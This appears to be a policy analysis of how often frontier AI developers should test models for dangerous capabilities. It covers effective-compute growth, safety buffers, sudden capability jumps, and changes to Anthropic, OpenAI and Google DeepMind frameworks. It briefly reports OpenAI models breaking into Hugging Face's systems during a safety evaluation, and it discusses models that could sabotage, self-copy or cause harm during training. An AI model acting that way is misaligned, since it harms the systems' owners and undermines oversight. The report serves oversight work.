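The data are also sparse. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so many of the best models are missing, and a trend line for one level of capability may rest on a handful of points. In an extreme example from the Epoch AI review, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. That rate is implausible, but less obvious distortions of the same kind can affect any estimate based on a few releases.

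Statistical models use the data more fully but need stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, pointed out that this biases the result if the developers with the best methods tend to do larger or smaller training runs than the rest. The review's author, who worked on the original study, concedes that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

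#### The case for slower progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm have been modest. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data, these improvements have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. The post attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, such as material that companies pay experts to write.

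OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small open-source project, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600x less. The post suggests one breakdown of the saving: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from running the hardware more efficiently, and 8x from better data. Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is 100x, or slightly less than 2x a year (own arithmetic). The breakdown is guesswork, and the author claims no expertise in training language models. But the total comes from two actual training runs, and it is hard to reconcile with software progress of 10x a year over the whole period, at least for small models.

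The post also warns of double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60 to 40 per cent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60 per cent, they might reasonably call this a 1.5x improvement in software. But the extra operations are already in the FLOP count, so multiplying that count by 1.5 would exaggerate effective compute.

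Whether a gain comes from an algorithm or from better data makes no difference to an evaluation schedule, because both make the model more capable for the same compute. The case for slow algorithmic progress therefore lowers the estimate of A by less than it first appears. The dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found is a more serious problem, because it implies that the software factor will shrink when growth in physical compute slows.

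#### Post-training

Anthropic's 3x factor for post-training remains the least supported of the three. Epoch AI notes that the policy gives no reasoning for it, and that companies publish too little about their post-training compute to estimate a trend. The published results cover individual techniques and don't show how often new ones appear.

It is safer to estimate A × P as a single quantity. Anthropic's two factors multiply to 8.4x a year (own arithmetic), which is close to the review's best guess of 10x for all software progress. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because one figure includes an informal guess and the other is a personal judgement. Multiplying MIRI's 16x to 60x by 3x would count post-training twice, because MIRI's figure already includes it.

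### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models (the models as they are after pretraining), which outsiders rarely see. The losses appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposes shared limits on development. OpenAI measured each model's log-perplexity on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

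GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. Pachocki says that the later model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the log-perplexities use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then 47 per cent (own arithmetic).

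The loss fell unevenly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who listed the points on OpenAI's graph, observes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which came almost three years earlier. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and then dropped steeply during 2026. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

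OpenAI's models improved between 2023 and 2025, when the company introduced reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capabilities without reducing perplexity. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in the period came from post-training. GPT-4.5 was an exception, a larger model with a loss similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. The flat stretch therefore partly reflects a decision to build products on smaller base models. A trigger based on this series alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

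Some of the flatness could also be an artefact of OpenAI's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the published numbers may not correct for. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary fits more text into each token, so each token is harder to predict and the average loss rises even if the model is equally good. If the new tokeniser needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, a loss of 0.91 would become about 0.96 (own arithmetic, with an illustrative percentage). An uncorrected change would hide progress in the newer models.

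OpenAI admits that the test set is also small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is a product of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. One partial outside check comes from Microsoft, which tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokeniser and reported a loss of 0.819, about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that two companies can compare losses when they share a test set, but not whether OpenAI's older models belong on the same scale.

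#### Why the series does not give a growth rate

The multiple of effective compute implied by these losses depends on the loss floor, which OpenAI does not know. The table shows what multiple the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would imply under different assumptions (own calculations). The exponents come from fits to ordinary text by Kaplan et al. and Gundlach et al., and may not hold for OpenAI's code.

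| Assumed floor | Multiple with exponent 0.05 | Multiple with exponent 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37x | 7x |
| 0.3 | 280x | 21x |
| 0.5 | 9,000x | 130x |

With the exponent at 0.05, raising the floor from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the estimated effective-compute multiple from about 280x to about 9,000x. The published series gives no reason to prefer either floor. Small measurement errors also matter. If the true loss of the latest model were 0.75 instead of 0.76, the multiple would rise by a factor of 1.6 with the lower floor and 2.2 with the higher one.

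The disagreement looks smaller when expressed as annual growth. If the later model came out about three and a half years after GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, 280x is an average of 5x a year and 9,000x is about 13x a year (own arithmetic). Both rates are plausible for pretraining, where Anthropic's figures for compute and algorithms multiply to 12x a year.

But the average doesn't show how much the fall steepened, which matters most to someone setting a schedule. If GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-4, nearly the whole fall happened within about a year. In that case, growth in 2026 was between 21x and 9,000x, depending on the floor and the exponent, a range that includes Anthropic's threshold of 1,000x. Measuring from GPT-4.5 would give a lower figure, because part of the improvement had already come with that model by early 2025.

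OpenAI could narrow this range considerably by publishing a scaling curve for the methods it used for GPT-4, fitted on the same code. Until it does, the series is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up in 2026, but it doesn't support a reliable estimate of how fast effective compute is growing.

### Comparing rates and choosing a range

Growth figures often cover different periods, and converting between them requires powers. A year has four quarters, so the yearly growth factor is the quarterly factor raised to the fourth power. Growth of 4x every three months is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256x a year. Multiplying by four instead would give 16x, and overlooking the words "every three months" would give 4x. The quarterly factor is the fourth root of the yearly one.

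| Growth in a year | In six months | In three months |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 1.8x |
| 35x | 5.9x | 2.4x |
| 50x | 7.1x | 2.7x |
| 256x | 16x | 4.0x |
| 1,000x | 32x | 5.6x |

(Own calculations.)

Recent evidence supports a growth rate of roughly 10x to 50x a year for effective compute at the frontier, counting post-training. At the lower end, *From AGI to ASI* gives a combined rate of about 10x, which it calls conservative. Its 4x for compute and the 6x estimate it cites for algorithms would support a higher rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 5x for compute and 2x to 6x for algorithms, which multiply to between 10x and 30x. The 50x upper end combines 5x for compute with Epoch AI's best guess of 10x for software. Anthropic's 35x falls within the range, although it describes an earlier period. All arithmetic here is this report's own.

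These central estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's author gives an 80 per cent chance that software progress is between 2x and 50x a year. Even if physical compute grows at exactly 5x a year, total growth could therefore be anywhere from 10x to 250x. Sustained growth of 4x every three months, or 256x a year, is at the very top of what the evidence allows, though one developer could easily achieve 4x in a single quarter by releasing a much larger model or a new kind of post-training.

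Effective compute could also grow more slowly than 10x a year. If lead times cut the growth of training compute to 2.5x a year, and software gains shrank to 2x as a result, the total would be only 5x a year (own arithmetic). AI systems that speed up research could instead raise the rate, and Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

A policy that measures only the pretrained model needs a lower, narrower range. Physical compute grows 4x to 5x a year and pretraining methods improve 2x to 3x, so effective compute grows about 8x to 15x. Using the 35x figure for such a policy would overstate growth by a factor of two to four each year (own arithmetic).

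## Turning a growth rate into a time between evaluations

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it has grown by g^t. A compute trigger set at a multiple m is due when g^t = m. Taking logarithms gives the interval in years:

t = ln(m) / ln(g)

If effective compute grows 35x a year, it grows 4x every ln(4)/ln(35) = 0.39 years, so a 4x rule requires a new test every 4.7 months. The table gives the interval in months for other growth rates and multiples (own calculations).

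| Growth in a year | 2x trigger | 4x trigger | 6x trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 6.0 | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| 11.8x (compute and algorithms only) | 3.4 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 35x | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 256x | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000x | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The same 4x rule therefore means yearly tests for a developer whose effective compute grows 4x a year, and quarterly tests if it grows 256x. Recent evidence supports growth of 10x to 50x a year, which gives an interval of 7.2 months at the low end and 4.3 months at the high end.

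The interval depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, so large errors in the rate have a limited effect on it. Doubling the rate from 35x to 70x a year shortens the time effective compute takes to grow 4x only from 4.7 months to 3.9. Errors matter more when growth is slow. Doubling the rate from 4x to 8x a year shortens that time from 12 months to 8 (own arithmetic).

At Anthropic's figure of 2.8x a year, algorithmic progress would reach a 4x evaluation trigger every 16 months, even if the developer's training runs never got larger (own arithmetic).

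### Inside a training run

These intervals are averages over years. A single developer's best model improves in steps rather than along a smooth exponential. It stays roughly the same for months until a new training run overtakes it. During the run, the chips work at a roughly constant speed, so training compute grows linearly.

Take a 90-day run that will end at 16 times the effective compute of the model the developer last evaluated, using the same methods. It passes each mark on these days (own arithmetic):

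| Effective compute relative to the last evaluated model | Day of the run |
|---|---|
| 1x | 5.6 |
| 2x | 11.3 |
| 4x | 22.5 |
| 8x | 45 |
| 16x | 90 |

The developer's long-run trend may be only 4x a year. The formula would then put a year between 1x and 4x, but the run covers that step in 17 days. A developer that scheduled its tests by the trend would finish training before the first test. Better methods would make the run reach each multiple even sooner. If they are twice as efficient, the run passes 4x on day 11 and ends at 32x.

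Anthropic's October 2024 policy also uses the 1x mark. The company promised that if it already had a model that needed stricter security than it could provide, it would compare new models with that one during pretraining and pause if they reached 1x its effective compute. In the example, the pause would come on the sixth day.

A test during training may also underestimate the finished model. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a partly trained model has not yet gone through the later fine-tuning stages, and that its performance may lag behind the compute spent on it so far. The company's remedy was to fine-tune the checkpoint (the model's saved state partway through training) before testing it. It also considered adjusting the difficulty of the tasks and, at higher safety levels, doing the full fine-tuning.

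Loss is a better guide to a checkpoint's progress than the share of operations completed. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested checkpoints from models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and found that those with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well before and after fine-tuning, regardless of model size. A developer can therefore use loss to decide when a model has reached the 4x mark. If loss improves more slowly than the operation count suggests, the 4x mark comes later than day 22.5, and the remaining marks fall closer together near the end of the run.

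### Sizing the safety buffer

After a model narrowly passes, its successor keeps improving until the next test, then while that test is under way, and then until the developer has acted on the result. With all times in years, the buffer B must be at least

B = g^(T + D + R)

where T is the time between tests, D the length of a test and R the time needed to respond. Under a compute trigger, the multiple itself replaces the first part, so B = m × g^(D + R).

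Suppose effective compute grows 35x a year, the developer tests every three months, and a test takes six weeks. Effective compute then grows 2.4x between tests and another 1.6x during the test, or 3.8x in all, if the developer stops training on the day the result arrives. If it instead kept training for three more months while it improved its security, it would need a buffer of 9.2x (own arithmetic).

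A pause stops the growth of training compute, but others may still find better ways to use the model. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore accounted for the possibility that, in the months after a test, someone might steal the model or modify it through the company's fine-tuning service.

The growth rate affects the buffer much more than it affects the interval. With the same three months and six weeks, the buffer must be 2.4x at a growth rate of 10x a year, 4.3x at 50x and 8x at 256x (own arithmetic). A developer that is unsure of its growth rate can therefore make a reasonable guess at when to test and still set a buffer that is far too small.

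#### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In 2023, Anthropic set its 6x buffer larger than the 4x interval so that training could "continue safely while evaluations take place". It did not explain why it chose 6x rather than 5x or 10x.

Under the interval formula, the leftover factor of 1.5 lasts about six weeks if effective compute grows 35x a year, and three and a half months if it grows 4x a year. In the 90-day run, the model gets from 4x to 6x in 11 days. A month-long test that began at the 4x mark would end with the model at 9.3x, well past the buffer (own arithmetic). The scheme was adequate for growth along the trend, but for a large run Anthropic would have had to pause training during the test or start testing much earlier.

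Turning a 6x buffer into a pass mark is even harder. To test whether a model was close to being able to copy itself and gather resources, Anthropic planned to use simpler tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. The model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would count as a warning. Anthropic called the 50 per cent mark conservative and said that this mark implemented the buffer, but it offered no measurement showing that a model passing half the tasks would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Showing this would require plotting task scores against effective compute and extending the curve to a level of ability that no model had yet reached.

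Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024, saying the science of evaluations was too immature to predict precisely how large it should be. Instead, it asked staff for informal forecasts of how much scores would rise before the next round of evaluations through further training and better prompting. This reflects what anyone knows more candidly, but outsiders can't check these forecasts the way they could check a fixed number.

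Google's safety framework includes a buffer, but Google gives neither the buffer's size nor the usual frequency of tests. Google says that it may test more often if progress makes the buffer inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave the framework 10 per cent for evaluation frequency. It also criticises Google's commitment to test again when a model has meaningful new capabilities. A jump in capabilities may be too large for the developer's safeguards by the time the developer notices it.

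### How long a thorough evaluation takes

The worked case assumes six weeks, somewhat longer than Anthropic's target of about a month, but there is little public evidence on the true figure. According to miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks. The post is a compilation of disclosed testing times, made with AI help and only spot-checked.

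In practice, outside testers often get much less time. The same compilation lists six days for METR's testing of OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks for its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, a testing company, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the experiments would have taken too long. Developers set these times, so they are weak evidence of how long good tests take. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now have days where they used to have weeks, and that shared, rate-limited access keeps them from running large tests in that time.

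Wider assessments take longer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two earlier risk assessment exercises, one from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. If a full evaluation took three months, a developer testing every three months at 35x growth would need a buffer of 5.9x instead of 3.8x (own arithmetic).

A three-day test allows a smaller buffer than a month-long one only if it finds the same capabilities. At 35x a year, effective compute grows only about 3 per cent in three days, but if the testers miss a capability that they would have found in a month, the warning comes one whole interval late.

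The length of a test also limits how small the multiple can be. If effective compute grows 35x a year, a 2x trigger is reached every 2.3 months, and a six-week test takes more than half of that time. At 1,000x a year, the next test is due before the last one has finished. The developer must then run tests in parallel, pause training, or accept a larger multiple with a larger buffer.

Testing during training may matter more than testing before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful goals could do damage during training or internal tests, before anyone outside the company uses it. Axios reported his view days after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety evaluation. For this kind of risk, the relevant evaluation deadlines are the ones that fall during the training run.

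### Capabilities that appear within one step

All these calculations assume that risk rises smoothly with effective compute. But a dangerous ability could be absent at 1x and well developed at 4x. The earlier test would then give the developer no warning, and a sixfold buffer would help little because there would be no rising score on which to base an alarm threshold.

Gradual improvement on the steps of a task can produce a sudden jump in success on the whole task. Suppose a model must get 20 consecutive steps right to complete an attack. If its success rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 1 per cent to 36 per cent (own arithmetic, assuming the steps are independent). A test of the complete attack would show almost no success before the jump. Tests of single steps would show the improvement earlier, which is a good reason to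 set alarms on simpler tasks, as Anthropic did.

#### Evidence on the size of jumps

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defends a version of the smoothness assumption called approximate continuity. Under this assumption, general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, though not necessarily with calendar time, since AI systems may speed up research. It allows for surprises as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a jump in one narrow skill may do little harm if the model lacks the other skills that an attack requires.

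Their best evidence concerns averages over many tasks. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute used to train it. In another, forecasts of broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by up to 20 points. Even forecasts with that much error can give a useful warning, but a schedule for dangerous-capability evaluations depends on particular skills, which are less predictable.

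On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found that most reported jumps were no larger than 50 percentage points. In only a few cases did a model go from chance to above 90 per cent in one step. GPT-3 did so on a set of maths word problems, and GPT-4 on a test of whether a model can judge a past decision without being misled by its outcome. Training compute grew roughly tenfold or more in both steps, so a 4x schedule would have added at least one test partway through each. Nobody knows how models would have scored at those points, because no models of intermediate size were available.

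These cases are reassuring about jumps from nothing to mastery within a 4x increase in effective compute, but less reassuring about smaller jumps. A rise from chance to 50 per cent could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly and tell when an attempt has worked.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) provides less favourable evidence. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably. Among the other 28, some scores fell as models grew, some rose and fell, some were noisy or had no trend, and some took off suddenly. These sudden "breakthroughs" could make a 4x schedule fail. Noisy tasks are also a problem because a more capable model can score lower by chance and pass a test that it should have failed.

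#### Can better measurement remove the jumps?

All-or-nothing scoring causes part of the irregularity. Shah and colleagues accept that progress often looks smoother on continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, but they warn that researchers tend to find the smooth measure only after the jump has happened. Snell and colleagues still saw sudden improvement on two standard benchmarks with a continuous score. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that careful metrics reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

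The same paper reports that pretraining loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Adding many biology papers to the data could change what a model can do in biology with little change in its overall loss. A major change in the data is therefore a reason to test again, even if measured effective compute has risen by less than 4x.

Snell and colleagues also offer a way to predict when an ability will appear. They fine-tuned small models that could do no better than chance on a task, and found that fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models than prompting did. With more fine-tuning examples, it appeared in still weaker models. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning. In some cases the method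 worked with models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear.

A lead of 4x is exactly what a 4x schedule requires, since each round of testing could then cover the step to the next. The margin for error is uncomfortable, though. The predicted losses were within 0.1 of the true ones, and many were much closer, but on a scaling curve with a floor of 1.70 and a current loss of 2.20, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to between 11x and 87x in effective compute, depending on the exponent (own arithmetic). The researchers also chose tasks that larger models could already do so that they could check the answers, which isn't possible for a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown.

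Fine-tuning is still worth the time it takes. If it reveals an ability before ordinary prompting would, a developer that fine-tunes its models for every evaluation gets some of its safety buffer from that earlier detection. How much depends on the task and on whether the developer has suitable examples to train on.

As Shah and colleagues point out, less predictable capabilities require wider margins, which beyond some point become impractical for any developer. A more practical response is to take smaller steps close to a threshold. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic could limit further training of a model that tested just below a threshold to less than the usual 4x increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were ready. A 2x limit would halve the logarithmic growth between tests, leaving a sudden capability less room to develop before the next one, but the developer would need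 twice as many tests to cover the same growth.

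## What AI developers have committed to, and what they changed

Between September 2023 and May 2024, three companies adopted plans to repeat their dangerous-capability tests each time effective compute grew by a set multiple. Anthropic chose 4x, OpenAI 2x and Google DeepMind 6x. All three have since dropped their multiples. Anthropic kept its multiple the longest, until February 2026, and has explained its changes in detail. Most of what outsiders know about following such a schedule therefore comes from Anthropic.

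### The first triggers

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It also set a budget of 1 per cent of compute for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full abilities.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The breakthrough clause covers advances that a compute measure might miss, but breakthroughs are easier to recognise in hindsight.

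Google DeepMind published its first *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The company said it was aiming to evaluate its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, but it did not promise to do so. It also planned to design "early warning evaluations" that would raise an alarm if a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of evaluations.

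The table compares each company's calendar trigger with the time effective compute takes to grow by that company's multiple. It shows this time without post-training gains (11.8x growth a year) and with them (35x a year; own calculations).

| Developer | Compute trigger | At 11.8x a year | At 35x a year | Calendar trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 6.7 months | 4.7 months | Three months |
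| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x | 3.4 months | 2.3 months | No fixed period |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | 8.7 months | 6.0 months | Three months of fine-tuning progress |

At both rates, Anthropic and Google would normally have reached their three-month limits before their compute triggers. The compute triggers mattered mainly when a developer started a training run much larger than its last one.

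### Anthropic's move from three months to six

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the 4x trigger but extended the calendar trigger from three months to six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

At the same time, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, in which it admitted several shortfalls:

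- It had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said that its teams had used the time to improve elicitation, which made the evaluations better.
- Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, the tests had not been explicitly designed to establish the 6x safety buffer. Staff relied on observation and rough predictions instead.
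- The company had replaced the sample tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. The delay was trivial, but the missing techniques were more serious. If testers overlook an enhancement worth 5x in effective compute, they underestimate the model by the equivalent of 5.4 months of growth at 35x a year (own arithmetic). An Anthropic employee who had worked on the new policy later acknowledged that the company had fallen significantly short on elicitation. He said the models were far enough below the danger thresholds that they would not have crossed them even with better elicitation.

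This supports Anthropic's case for the longer interval, since a test that is on time but leaves out step-by-step reasoning can be more misleading than a thorough one three months later. But the company could also have hired more testers, or run quick tests every three months and thorough ones every six. The claim that frequent testing lowered the quality of the tests also rests on Anthropic's own account.

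The longer interval allowed more progress to go untested. Because the two triggers covered pretraining and post-training separately, a model could come close to both limits without reaching either. At Anthropic's guess of 3x a year, post-training multiplies effective compute by 1.7 in six months. An increase of just under 4x from pretraining brings the total to about 6.9x, more than the old 6x buffer would have covered. With a three-month limit, the total would have been 5.3x (own arithmetic), which is within that buffer.

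#### When the six months begin

Anthropic's 2023 policy could be read as requiring each round of evaluations to finish within three months of the last one. This is awkward for a developer that does not know how long the tests will take. Anthropic later specified when a round should start and allowed about a month to finish it. By our calculation, the gap between two sets of results could therefore grow from three months to about seven.

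The new procedure had two stages. Anthropic would "routinely test models" in a preliminary assessment to find out whether any was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through comprehensive testing. A model qualified if it met either of two conditions:

1. It performed better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, by an amount equivalent to at least 4x in effective compute.
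2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

If a model met neither condition, the developer did not have to test it further. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

Critics objected to the word "routinely" because it set no date for the preliminary assessment. One critic argued that Anthropic should promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The employee who had worked on the policy replied that the policy already promised this. Another participant pointed out that a rule about when testing starts does not guarantee a finished assessment every six months. The critic accepted that Anthropic surely intended a maximum of six months, but said the unclear wording made it harder to state Anthropic's commitments and compare them with those of other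 companies.

The critics were right about the text, which allowed more than six months between comprehensive assessments. If Anthropic ran preliminary assessments two, five and eight months after a comprehensive one, the six-month condition would not yet apply at month five. The company would not notice that it applied until month eight, and would finish testing in month nine (own arithmetic). Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned to work this way, but the wording "at least every six months" would have ruled it out.

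In March 2025, Anthropic said it planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of relevant datasets, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. The May 2025 revision changed only which insiders the security standard had to protect against and left the compute trigger as it was.

### What replaced Anthropic's multiple

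Before the trigger was removed, Anthropic had begun to tie some of its safety work to capability. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Anthropic explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and that the necessary assessments were more subjective than it would like.

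Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with Version 3.0, which has no compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models it has released and any models in internal use that could pose significant additional risks. It presents the evaluation results, describes the safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

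Between reports, two events require a published discussion of a particular model:

- Anthropic releases a model that it judges to be significantly more capable than those it has already covered.
- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significant additional risks. The company then has 30 days to publish.

The main reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was a collective action problem: if one developer pauses to put safeguards in place while less careful ones continue, the world may end up less safe. This explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, but it isn't an argument against testing at every 4x increase in effective compute, because a developer can test on schedule without pausing. More relevantly, Anthropic acknowledged that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold.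 This supports flexible tests, but a developer could still run them at fixed intervals.

Multiples of scale now appear only in the 9x example mentioned earlier, which Anthropic uses to explain what doubling the rate of AI progress would mean, not to decide when to test.

#### Judgement in place of a number

Outsiders could rarely check whether an Anthropic model had reached the 4x threshold, but they could at least ask for the figure. The "significantly more capable" standard has no such figure. The 30 days for an internal model begin when Anthropic makes its determination, which may be some time after staff start using the model, so a slow decision postpones the deadline.

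Anthropic has also changed which earlier models it compares a new release with. Under version 3.0, it used the models in its most recent Risk Report. Under the current version, in force since July 2026, it uses every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card (the safety document published with a release). This avoids duplicate work but makes the combined effect of several small steps easier to overlook. Suppose Anthropic releases three models in five months, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. The third has 5.8 times the effective compute of the model that preceded the series, so a 4x rule would have required a comprehensive assessment by then (own arithmetic). Under the current rule, Anthropic could decide that no single step was significant. The system cards and the next Risk Report would reduce the risk of overlooking the combined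 increase, provided that their analysis was thorough.

The July revision also allows a Risk Report to describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wants these reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months, which is difficult if staff have to add last-minute changes. As in 2024, the company accepted older information in return for better analysis. If reports come six months apart, the information in the latest one may be seven months old by the time the next appears. In seven months, effective compute would grow 3.8x at a rate of 10x a year, and 9.8x at 50x a year (own arithmetic).

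A larger gap is that Anthropic's current timing rules do not require tests during training, because they apply to models that the company has released or uses internally. In 2023, Anthropic explicitly promised to test during a training run whenever effective compute had risen fourfold. It may well run such tests anyway. In the 90-day run described earlier, which ends at 16x, the old rule would have required tests on day 22 and the last day, while the current rules set no test date before the model is in use.

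Anthropic issued its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment of misaligned models the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Regular tests at fixed steps of scale are one way to reduce this danger.

#### A 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

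The wait gives testers a head start before a new model can speed up work on its successor. But two weeks is only about half the time Anthropic used to allow for a comprehensive assessment and decision. As quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the commitment lets the wait end after a fixed number of days without requiring a test result. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI companies to stop rather than slow down, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI systems begin to improve themselves, in which case the waits would total 84 days (own arithmetic).

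The waiting period would contribute more to evaluation if Anthropic also promised to finish its most important tests before the period ended, because a delay without a test gives people time to notice a problem but does not require anyone to look for one.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI dropped its 2x effective compute trigger when it rewrote the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The 2025 version applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, if OpenAI's existing safeguards don't cover the risks at that threshold. This includes AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

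OpenAI now divides the testing into two stages. The first uses automated tests, called scalable evaluations, that are quick enough to run often. Each has a preset indicator score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives" then examine the capability more closely, for example with human experts. This approach resembles a capability trigger. It suits frequent releases and detects post-training gains that a pretraining measure would miss. Its weakness is that the framework ties testing mainly to deployment, whereas the 2x rule also applied during training.

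Google DeepMind removed the 6x and three-month figures in February 2025 and did not restore them in its September 2025 revision. It now says it will evaluate its most powerful models regularly and look at any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Each early warning evaluation has an alert threshold, set low enough that a model scoring below it should not reach a critical capability level before Google tests it again.

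When progress speeds up, Google may adjust the alert threshold instead of testing more often. This approach is sound in principle and can handle changes in the growth rate better than a fixed 6x rule. But because Google publishes neither its test interval nor the size of its buffer, outsiders can't tell whether a given threshold is low enough.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment that gave Google 10 per cent for evaluation frequency, graded twelve companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, so Google also scored low overall. The assessment predates Anthropic's rewrite, so any credit Anthropic received for its schedule was for the rule of 4x or six months, which it abandoned two months later.

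Testing methods change quickly and nobody can measure effective compute precisely, so companies had good reasons to make their tests more flexible. They could have done so without giving up a maximum interval between evaluations. A developer can promise a full evaluation at least every six months and still decide at the time which tests to run. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to this, although the deadline applies to publishing a report, and the policy doesn't say how recent each test in it must be.

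### What the law requires

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes developers' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of these laws requires a new evaluation whenever effective compute grows by a fixed multiple.

#### The European Union

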